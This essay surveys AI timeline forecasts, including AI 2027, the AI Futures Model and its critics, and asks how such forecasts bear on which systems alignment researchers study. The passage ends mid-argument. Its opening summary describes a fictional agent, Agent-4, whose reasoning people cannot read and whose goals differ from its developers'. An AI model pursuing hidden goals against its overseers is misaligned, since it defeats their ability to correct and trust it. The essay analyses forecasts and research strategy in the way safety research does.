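AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains a series of AI agents, each of which helps to build the next. The early ones are language models that write code and take instructions like employees. Agent-3 automates coding in March 2027. It does much of its thinking in a form that people can't read, and it learns by a version of iterated distillation and amplification, the method in Shimi's example. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, but algorithms improve only four times as fast, because experiments still need compute. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person and doesn't share its developers' goals. The scenario has two endings, one in which OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 and one in which it returns to systems with readable reasoning.

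AI 2027 describes Agent-4, a hypothetical AI system, in enough detail that an alignment researcher could in principle start working on it now. The quantitative model behind the scenario is much less specific about the system. It estimates how quickly AI becomes able to do research, and it would give the same dates for a system with readable reasoning and loyal goals.

Eli Lifland and his co-authors forecast when coding would be automated by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons to the level of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of a company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. For each later milestone, they estimated how long people would need to reach it without AI, then divided by the speed-up from the AI available at that stage. A step that would take people four years takes under ten months if AI makes research five times as fast.

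In an interview for AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland explains that the story is set in 2027 because that was close to the year the team considered most likely. The most likely year can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, and the model's median with his settings was December 2028.

### A curve that reaches infinity

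The best-known criticism of the model is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal. Almost a million people had visited the scenario's website within a few weeks, and titotal suspected that they were responding to a gripping story with graphs that looked more rigorous than they were.

titotal's main target was the shape of the curve. On METR's chart, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Lifland gave a 45 percent probability to a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before, even without any help from AI in research. Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than its predecessor. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

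T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

If T is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite in 45 months. The current horizon doesn't enter this calculation, so a model that can do one-second tasks and one that can do one-day tasks reach an infinite horizon on the same date if their next doublings take equally long. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the 10 percent, which nobody has measured. titotal argued that the superexponential curve had no empirical support and that the choice of formula was arbitrary.

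Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland accepted several corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He agreed that a graph the team had publicized did not show a typical run of the model. But he defended making estimates without data, since a model that omitted those quantities would leave out much of what matters. He thought that going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years should be far easier than going from one day to ten. Even without a superexponential curve, he put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10 percent. An updated version of the model, which Lifland called the "least bad" timelines model available, had medians of 2029 and 2030, depending on the method, and a 25 to 40 percent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

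The argument for some upward bend is sound. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so any curve that leads to such an AI must go to infinity at some point. But the argument doesn't determine when the bend starts or how sharp it is, and the forecast date depends on both. A reader who found the model convincing in 2025 was mostly trusting the judgment of the people who set its parameters. That judgment deserved some weight, given Kokotajlo's record, but it was a different kind of evidence from a measured trend.

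### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the team replaced this model with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the automation of coding, the automation of research and the subsequent takeoff together. Its main milestones are these:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
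| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI's lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

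The simulation tracks effective compute, and the modelers first have to estimate how much of it an Automated Coder requires. In the first version, they estimated how METR's time horizon grows with effective compute, guessed the horizon at which AI could replace a coding staff, and used the two to find the effective compute required. As effective compute approaches that level in the simulation, AI does a growing share of the coding.

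Faster coding lets a company set up experiments sooner, but a shortage of compute limits how many it can run. The model therefore includes a second skill, research taste, which covers choosing research directions and experiments, and learning from the results. Lifland estimates that the best human researchers get about four times as much from an experiment as the median researcher. Better taste can speed up research even when a company can't run more experiments.

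Coding labor, experimental compute and research taste together determine research output. This output improves algorithms, but more slowly as ideas get harder to find. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which improves both coding and taste, and the cycle repeats. The modelers run the simulation many times with different parameter values to get a distribution of dates.

Once AI does all of the research, whether progress accelerates depends largely on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose that after each doubling of AI capability, the next doubling requires twice as much research, but AI learns 2.5 times as much from each experiment. The next doubling then takes 80 percent as long (2/2.5). If AI learns only 1.6 times as much, the next doubling takes 25 percent longer, and progress slows unless the company gets more compute. In some runs of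 the model, superintelligence arrives months after a Superhuman AI Researcher, while in others the acceleration fades. Lifland gave a 30 percent chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and 60 percent within three years.

The new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. Most of the change came from the modeling and little from new evidence. In particular, the team now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before it could fully automate coding. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. His own forecast was later, mid-2032, to allow for shortages of training data and mistakes in the model.

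### April 2026: faster horizons

Three months later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) again moved the dates earlier, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. They had switched to METR's revised test and added new models, whose horizons continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

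By a simple estimate, Kokotajlo's two modest changes of judgment shorten the timeline by about two years. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. Going from one hour to one year therefore takes about 11 doublings (log₂ 2,000), or 44 months at four months each. On his earlier assumptions, going from one hour to three years takes about 12.6 doublings and 69 months. A constant four-month doubling time gives a date in late 2029. The model's median is more than a year earlier because its doublings speed up.

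### August 2026: extrapolating uplift minus one

The team was still unhappy with time horizons as an anchor. Nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did, and resolving the old dispute about superexponential curves could still change the answer greatly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added company revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers) as anchors.

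They preferred coding uplift. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves AI's contribution. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives, and D is the doubling time of uplift minus one, then

time until AC = D × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The contribution of AI has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives a range of more than two and a half years:

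| Input changed | Time needed | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| AC requires an uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

The uplift of 4 was the average answer in an April survey of Anthropic staff, and 1.04 is the low end of METR's troubled attempt to repeat its developer trial. The two figures come from different people using different tools, and both are probably biased, in opposite directions. The date is less sensitive to the uplift that defines an Automated Coder, which was the weak point of the horizon method.

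The evidence for the doubling time is also thin. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The team lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. If employees always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same factor, the exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time. But some of the increase could come from a change of method, because the first figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the second was a geometric mean from a different survey.

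One reader raised the more basic problem that AI might make engineers 20 times as fast and still be useless without them, in which case no company would dismiss them. The full model is meant to address this by including the share of coding tasks that AI can do, and it assumes that this share eventually reaches 100 percent. That seems reasonable in the long run, but AI could remain unable to do the last few tasks for some time after uplift reaches 20.

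The AI Futures Project found that the leading developer's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. It extended this trend to estimate the revenue of a company that had just automated coding. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers, so the project assumed that revenue growth would soon slow.

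All three anchors gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. He took this as a reason for slightly more confidence, since he had guessed the parameters without calculating the results. But he had still chosen every parameter himself, and the team admitted that its members might have been unconsciously confirming what they already believed. Agreement between three separate forecasters would have been stronger evidence, and the three forecasters disagreed by more than two years:

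| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The team also made clear for the first time that these dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Its earlier supporting documents had implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but the authors had given this little thought, and some had assumed the opposite. The simulation also now included the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a new algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

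### Checking AI 2027 against events

The scenario itself provides another way to forecast. If events follow it at some fraction of its speed, a forecaster can stretch its remaining dates by the same fraction. The team counts from the scenario's publication in early April 2025 (2025.25) and uses the start of 2027 for an Automated Coder, so

date of AC = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace of the measurable predictions for 2025 at about 65 percent, which gives the end of 2027. By July, with more data, they estimated about 75 percent, which gives mid-2027. The August update widened the estimate to a range of 70 to 90 percent.

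The 65 percent figure is an average of results that varied considerably. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, AI 2027 predicted 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions before averaging them; a plain average of the individual predictions gives 75 percent.

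The grade for AI 2027's time horizon forecast depends on whether progress is compared with the misleading graph from 2025 or with the model itself. METR's 80% horizon had grown at 66 percent of the pace on the graph but at 104 percent of the pace in a central run of the model, so the corrected forecast did well on METR's tasks. However, Naam compared the original scenario with the companies' own records and found that its horizons at 80 percent success were 111 times as long as those OpenAI's staff were actually seeing, and 114 times as long as those Google's staff were seeing. AI 2027 may have been nearly right about the benchmark but far too early about the work the benchmark is supposed to represent.

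Most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions for 2025 held up. Agents that book trips and order food struggled to find users, while coding agents spread quickly. The chapter on mid-2026 was less accurate. It predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and prioritize acquiring compute, but the team saw no sign that this had happened. Its prediction of the technical gap was close. It put Chinese models six months behind, and they were about seven months behind.

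### November 2026: a failed prediction

In a reply under the model's December 2025 announcement, one of the AI Futures Project's authors said he looked forward to comparing the model with real data on how much AI speeds up research before full automation. Eleven months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic provided an estimate, and the model matched it poorly.

Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had published his settings for the model, the most aggressive on the team. Under those settings, the chance of a speed-up at least that large in November 2026 was less than 4 percent. The mistake was in the part of the model that the team had changed most in December, when it lowered its estimates of early speed-ups and so made its forecast dates several years later.

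The result was also hard to reconcile with the grading of AI 2027. In August the team had found that software research uplift was well behind the scenario's pace, partly because it had lowered its estimate of the starting point. In November it estimated that the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's contribution grew very quickly between the two updates, or at least one of the estimates was very wrong.

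The team now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of one before 2029. The authors also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, before 2028. They based this on several methods:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
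| Extend the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the increase in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, if software progress can sustain itself | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

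The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from Anthropic or METR's conclusions about the company. If reinforcement learning for reasoning caused much of Anthropic's acceleration, as Nostalgebraist suspects, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

### What filtering the runs can justify

The team got the February 2027 date by keeping the existing model and all its parameter distributions, then discarding every simulated run in which AI was not speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. This effectively conditions the forecast on new evidence, which is right if the model is sound, because runs that contradict what has already happened should be dropped.

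The surviving runs also hint at what was missing from the model. In the typical surviving run, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026, which is higher than the model's usual assumption. This has some independent support from preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers.

The team considered several explanations for the failure, including wrong parameter values and a wrong model structure, but could not settle on one. A leading candidate was how the model treated coding shortly before full automation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also left open whether coding uplift, AI's performance at research itself or something else had exceeded expectations.

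The choice of explanation affects the forecast. If AI already has good research taste, it has little left to learn before it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. If the speed-up comes almost entirely from coding, AI may have little more to gain from coding and still need most of the improvement in taste. Runs of both kinds can produce a speed-up of 1.7, and the filter weights them by how plausible the team considered their parameters before the surprise.

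A second problem is that a surprising result should also reduce trust in the model itself. Suppose a forecaster was 80 percent sure in August that the model was broadly right, and thought that the alternatives gave a 20 percent chance to the speed-up METR reported. Taking the model's own figure as 4 percent, the probability that it is right falls to

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.44

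Filtering skips this step because it assumes that the true course of events is among the model's runs. The team partly made up for this by consulting simpler methods.

Even within the model, the result depends on which facts the filter uses. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than most of the surviving runs had shown. The 1.7 is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, its own contribution could be anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6, and at the low end the August model would have been only slightly wrong.

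The filtered model is therefore good evidence that very little time remains if AI really has sped up progress 1.7-fold and the loop works roughly as the model describes, but it can't confirm either condition. Its forecast is easy to test because its median date was only three months after publication. Mowshowitz thought the update went in the right direction, but he still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worried that some people were overreacting.

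### Compute and the case for slower progress

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, makes the most detailed case against the November update in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind about what they implied.

His best argument is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experimental compute. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If Anthropic's total acceleration is 1.9, that leaves a factor of about 1.5 (1.9/1.24) for everything else. AI's contribution would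 be smaller than METR supposed but still substantial. The distinction matters more for the future, since a company can't shift compute to experiments indefinitely, and a speed-up that relied on doing so would level off.

Tadepalli also worked out what the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff would imply, using his earlier figure of 7 for how many times as fast AI makes each researcher. Under his assumptions, making researchers s times as fast is equivalent to having about s² times as many. An uplift of 7 would then be worth 49 times the headcount, and Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI models. He doubted that the researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep the latest AI. That makes the latest AI worth 1.67 times the headcount (1/0.6),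 which corresponds to an uplift of about 1.3 (√1.67).

This question is better than asking people for a multiple, because they have to name something they would give up. But OpenAI's researchers were comparing the latest AI with GPT-5.2, a fairly capable older model, so the 1.3 figure excludes whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. They also work at OpenAI, not Anthropic. The survey gives good reason to distrust an uplift of 7 or 12, but it doesn't show that the true figure at Anthropic is close to 1.3.

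Google DeepMind's recovery gave Tadepalli another reason for doubt. He and many other observers had expected companies with the best internal models to pull ahead. But in late 2026 Google caught up on public benchmarks with its new Gemini models, even though its published results on automating research looked less impressive than METR's account of Anthropic. Catching up should have been hard for DeepMind if AI assistance now determined the pace of research. Tadepalli conceded that Google may still be behind on models it hasn't released.

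Davidson pointed out that AI could fully automate AI research soon without progress then accelerating to superintelligence, a distinction that discussions of shorter timelines tend to blur. For progress to accelerate, each round of improvement must make the next one faster even with no additional compute. Davidson thought that a doubling of speed from more labor, if METR was right about it, refuted the strongest bottleneck views, on which extra labor achieves almost nothing without extra compute. But it didn't rule out the version he had always found most plausible, in which compute becomes the limit somewhat later. Some algorithms may also be discoverable only at larger scales, in which case researchers with a fixed amount of compute would run out of new ones to find.

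He also noted that skeptics who deny that AI labor caused the recent acceleration have to explain it some other way, for instance by the discovery of reinforcement learning for reasoning. That would mean research effort yields more progress than people had thought, which also strengthens the loop.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October, Tadepalli modeled the loop with compute and human labor held fixed. Standard models add up all research labor into one quantity, which implies that enough first-year students could replace the best researcher in the field. Tadepalli instead separated capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the company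 spreads the same compute over more tasks.

Progress accelerates in this model only if the returns on capability and efficiency are each greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the supply of automated labor and the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks. Tadepalli estimated returns of 3.45 for capability, using METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate is only just above 1, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 percent of his simulations.

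That is probably too high as an overall probability, because the model counts only the compute used to run AI researchers and leaves out the compute they need for experiments and training. The model is more useful for identifying the rate of efficiency progress as the input to measure. That rate accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

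## How forecasts are used to choose which AI systems to study

An alignment researcher who accepts that AI may take over AI research in 2027 still has to decide which AI systems to study. Many reason in two steps. First, if AGI is near, developers have little time to invent a different way of building it, so it will probably resemble current systems. Second, researchers can therefore prepare for AGI by studying current systems. The forecast supports only the premise that AGI is near, and either step can be wrong.

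### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

In 2016, four years before GPT-3, Paul Christiano argued that alignment researchers should give most of their attention to "prosaic AGI". He meant AGI that developers build by extending known techniques, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Work on aligning such systems became known as prosaic alignment.

Christiano claimed only that prosaic AGI had a better than 10 percent chance. He thought this was enough to justify studying it, because researchers could start immediately. If AGI comes from known techniques, they already know roughly what they will have to align, so they have no excuse for waiting. He also thought that missing details, such as the exact design of the network, would hold them back less than people assumed. Suppose each possible design needs a completely different approach, and the most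 likely design has probability q. A researcher who bets on that design is right with probability q, so knowing the right design in advance would make the work at most 1/q times as efficient, or four times if q is 25 percent.

His argument depended partly on when AGI would arrive. He thought AGI was more likely to be prosaic if it came soon. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as it was if AI arrived later, when many more people would have worked on the problem. He expected the research to be partly useful even if AGI required new ideas, because developers would combine those ideas with many existing techniques.

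Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that nobody had come close to showing this, and that strong evidence of infeasibility would also be valuable because it might persuade developers to take a different approach.

His bet on known techniques has done well, because developers still build their leading systems with deep learning. But his main example was a reinforcement learning system that runs an organization for profit. Someone who followed his advice in 2016 would have chosen the right family of techniques but had little reason to study language models, which differ from that system in ways that matter a lot for alignment.

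### DeepMind's stated assumptions

Research plans often leave assumptions of this kind unstated. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) states those behind Google DeepMind's plan and explains what each implies. Rohin Shah had earlier complained that the field lacked good accounts of how people would arrive at AGI, and the paper provides a fairly detailed one. The plan addresses AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

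| Assumption | What it implies for the research |
|---|---|
| Developers continue with the current paradigm | AI will learn from feedback, so researchers need reliable feedback |
| AI won't stop improving at human level | People will need AI's help to judge what AI does |
| AGI by 2030 is plausible | Safety measures should fit into existing training methods and be ready for use at any time |
| AI may accelerate AI research | AI will have to do much of the safety research |
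| General ability won't jump far ahead of compute and research effort | Researchers can test methods on existing systems and prepare for the next few steps |

The first assumption has the most influence on what DeepMind studies, because little of the work described below would apply to a machine programmed by hand. Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm as scaling up compute and data, using them for learning and search, and finding algorithms that use them more efficiently. A system that learns from feedback will learn the wrong thing if the feedback is wrong, and people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. DeepMind therefore works on amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. This takes a lot of resources, so the plan also includes monitoring, in which a system that needs fewer resources screens everything and sends only the most suspicious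 cases for a full check.

The assumption about dates narrows the plan further. Shah and colleagues left out foundational research that might take many years, although they thought it could make AI safer than quick measures could. This choice required only that they couldn't rule out 2030, rather than that they settle on a median date, and forecasters disagreed widely enough that they couldn't rule it out.

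The last assumption, approximate continuity, is that abilities grow gradually relative to inputs such as research work, rather than relative to calendar time. It would still hold if automated researchers did ten years' work in one year and abilities grew accordingly. It also allows occasional surprises, as long as they are limited to narrow skills and don't take a system from helpless to reliable in one step.

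In episode 45 of AXRP (Filan, 2025), Daniel Filan asked Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on this part of the paper, how much the phrase "current paradigm" rules out. Albanie said that developers could abandon transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, without breaking the assumption. Evolutionary search would also fit, but uploading human brains would not. Filan pointed out that a more specific assumption is harder to believe but justifies more research. DeepMind's assumption is broad enough that it will probably hold. It supports work on feedback for systems that learn, but it gives no particular reason to study the internal workings of transformers.

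Shah and colleagues defended the assumption for only about five years ahead. They relied on an Epoch AI study which found that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. They added that investment and expertise favor existing methods, and that no rival was close. Filan mentioned a cruder check, Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how long it has failed to happen. In its simplest form, if a paradigm has lasted n years, the chance that it lasts another k is

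(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

If the current paradigm had lasted 12 years by 2025, this rule gives it a 13/18 (72 percent) chance of lasting until 2030 and a 13/33 (39 percent) chance of lasting until 2045. These aren't serious forecasts, because the rule ignores everything people know about AI. But they show why the date of AGI matters to DeepMind's plan, which is a sensible bet if AGI arrives in 2030 and a doubtful one if it arrives in 2045.

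Shah and colleagues also considered what would happen if they were wrong. If progress within the current paradigm stalls, much of their research will no longer be needed, but the dangers it addresses will also lessen. If a new paradigm takes over, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate and they will have to rethink the whole approach.

### Wentworth's eighteen months

John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) argued in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* that timelines hardly affect what alignment researchers should do. He estimated that a competent team needs at most about 18 months to implement, test and deploy the best existing idea. He argued that researchers who expect takeoff sooner than that should start on that work now, and that everyone else should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding, whether takeoff is 10 years away or 100. Recruiting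 and training decisions, in his view, depend on whether takeoff is less than about five years away, because a newcomer may need that long to become useful.

One commenter objected that some research, such as work on defining agency, is worthwhile only if there is time to finish it. Wentworth disagreed because he thought good foundational research solves problems that many approaches share, which makes it useful before it is finished. His own work on abstraction began with theoretical questions about agents and turned out to be relevant to interpretability. If he is wrong and theories are mostly useless until complete, the difference between 5-year and 20-year timelines matters a great deal.

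Wentworth also noted that most forecasters at the time were confident that takeoff would not happen within 18 months. That has changed, since the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, so by Wentworth's own rule the date now matters. He accepted that his 18 months would shrink if AI made ideas quicker to implement, so a researcher with good coding agents can keep looking for better ideas somewhat longer.

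Daniel Paleka replied that Wentworth had overlooked the main way timelines affect research. He argued that whether AGI is less than 10 years away or 10 to 30 is strongly correlated with whether the first dangerous models will look like current ones. Methods for interpreting transformers might fail completely on another architecture. Paleka thought only one set of the interpretability results Anthropic published in 2022 had a chance of carrying over, those on superposition. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap.

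Wentworth agreed that the architecture was highly relevant, and said that evidence about it was the main benefit of timelines work. But he concluded that researchers should ask directly which architecture will take off first, or what properties it will have. In his view, the architecture influences the date, not the other way around.

Adam Jermyn gave a counterexample in which humanity loses the ability to make computer chips. AGI would then come much later, for reasons unrelated to which architecture people favor. The delay would give researchers time to discover more efficient designs, so deep learning would be less likely to reach AGI first. Wentworth said he would probably accept a narrower version of this argument, in which the time until current architectures take off, if nothing replaces them, helps determine which architecture takes off first.

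The narrower version describes a race. If T₁ is the time that current methods need to reach AGI and T₂ is the time until a different method gets there, then

P(AGI resembles current systems) = P(T₁ < T₂)

Compute-based forecasts and METR's trend line mostly estimate T₁. Few people forecast T₂, although the answer to Paleka's question depends just as much on T₂.

Asking about architecture directly also carries a risk. Thane Ruthenis warned in the same discussion that good evidence about which design will reach AGI first is also advice on how to build it. Kokotajlo had similar misgivings when he wrote about what people could do with more compute.

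### What moves the answer

An invented example shows how much a forecast can contribute. Let p be the probability that AGI comes early, a the probability that it resembles current systems if it does, and b the same probability if it comes late. The overall probability of resemblance is

R = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a is 90 percent and b is 40 percent. For a researcher who thinks AGI has a 60 percent chance of coming early, R is (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.4), or 70 percent. If new evidence lowers that estimate to 20 percent, R falls to (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.4), or 50 percent.

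| Input changed | R |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Chance of early AGI falls from 60% to 20% | 50% |
| Chance of resemblance if early falls from 90% to 60% | 52% |
| Chance of resemblance if late falls from 40% to 10% | 58% |

A 40-point shift in the probability of early AGI moves R by only 20 points, because the shift is multiplied by the difference between a and b. If a and b were equal, the date would not affect the choice of what to study. A 30-point drop in a has almost the same effect on R as the 40-point shift. R also depends more on a as early AGI becomes more likely. At p = 90 percent, R moves nine points for every ten-point change in a and only one point for every ten-point change in b. Wentworth's advice to ask about architecture directly is therefore better now than when he gave it.

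A fall in R from 70 to 50 percent may not change most researchers' plans either. At 70 percent, a researcher should study current systems unless work on other systems would be more than 2.3 times as productive (0.7/0.3). At 50 percent, the other work only has to be more productive. Most people can learn faster by experimenting on systems that exist than by theorizing about ones that don't, so they would choose current systems either way. But a neuroscientist who would be twice as productive working on brain-like AI would switch.

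The 90 percent figure is the most open to challenge, because it assumes that a few years is too short for a new method to overtake the old one. Suppose that at the normal pace of research, a new method has a 5 percent chance of doing so each year. Existing methods then have a 0.95², or 90 percent, chance of still leading after two years, and a 0.95¹⁸, or 40 percent, chance after eighteen. But if AI makes research five times as fast, two years contain ten years' worth of discoveries, and the two-year chance falls to 0.95¹⁰, or 60 percent. An early date is therefore much weaker evidence of resemblance if it is early because AI has begun to accelerate research. Current forecasts of an early date are based mainly on this acceleration.

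AGI could also come early if somebody discovers an unfamiliar design. *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, a 2022 reply to Wentworth, gives about a 5 percent chance that a system, probably one outside mainstream machine learning, will start improving itself explosively within five years. It recommends building a secure environment in which researchers can test models of any architecture, which is one way to prepare for a design that nobody can describe yet.

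### The case for studying other systems

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed argument for studying another kind of system. He estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see large language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. Byrnes thinks these models will never reach superintelligence, but that a different, "brain-like" kind of AI will.

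Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. He considers the cortex, its outer layer, to be a fairly uniform learning algorithm, built from about 100 million repeating units. The algorithm has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people have learned to farm, do science and build rockets with the same brain design. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, so Byrnes concludes that there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet.

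He expects it to need little computation, and guesses one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022. Getting from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas he reckons AI 2027 allows millions. This would undermine several of DeepMind's assumptions. Researchers would have few weaker versions to practice on, and tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, so restricting access to a few companies' models would achieve little.

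Byrnes thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away. Someone who expects language models to become superintelligent in 2031 could therefore agree with him about the date but disagree about almost everything an alignment researcher should do.

One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes answered that a long search doesn't prove that the answer is complicated, and gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem that was still unproved when he wrote. In November 2026, mathematicians had a proof, found with AI. Byrnes had predicted that language models would help to find the next paradigm only as ordinary research tools do, like search engines and code libraries. This is harder to believe of systems that contribute to such difficult proofs. If they can also find better learning algorithms, the new paradigm he expects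 could arrive sooner, with much of the research done by the AI he dismissed. Byrnes had considered that possibility and said that it might not matter to him, since he is concerned with what happens after the change.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* addresses people who think the need for a new paradigm will delay AGI. It argues that earlier paradigms took a long time mostly because developers had to scale them up, which a company with today's computing power could do quickly. It also argues that companies won't risk a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale. Byrnes would accept at least the first argument's conclusion that the change would be fast. The second argument is a good reason to doubt that a large company will switch soon, but it doesn't apply to the small groups working with toy models that Byrnes worries about.

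Other researchers doubt the dominant view but have no particular replacement in mind. They think AGI requires several more ideas as basic as gradient descent or probability theory, and that such ideas tend to depend on one another, so people have to find them in order. Rapid growth in compute makes AGI more likely each year only if compute is what developers lack. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) makes the related argument about safety that expectations of AGI, and the measures people use to judge it, should draw much more on animals and humans, the only general intelligences anyone has observed.

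These skeptics have a further argument that doesn't depend on their being right about AGI. If every funder agrees that AGI will probably come within ten years, and each supports the projects at the top of its own list, then slow projects get no money at all, even though everyone thinks they might be needed. Suppose that each doubling of the number of researchers studying a kind of system produces the same amount of useful progress. If a fraction x of them study current systems, the expected progress is proportional to

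R × ln x + (1 − R) × ln(1 − x)

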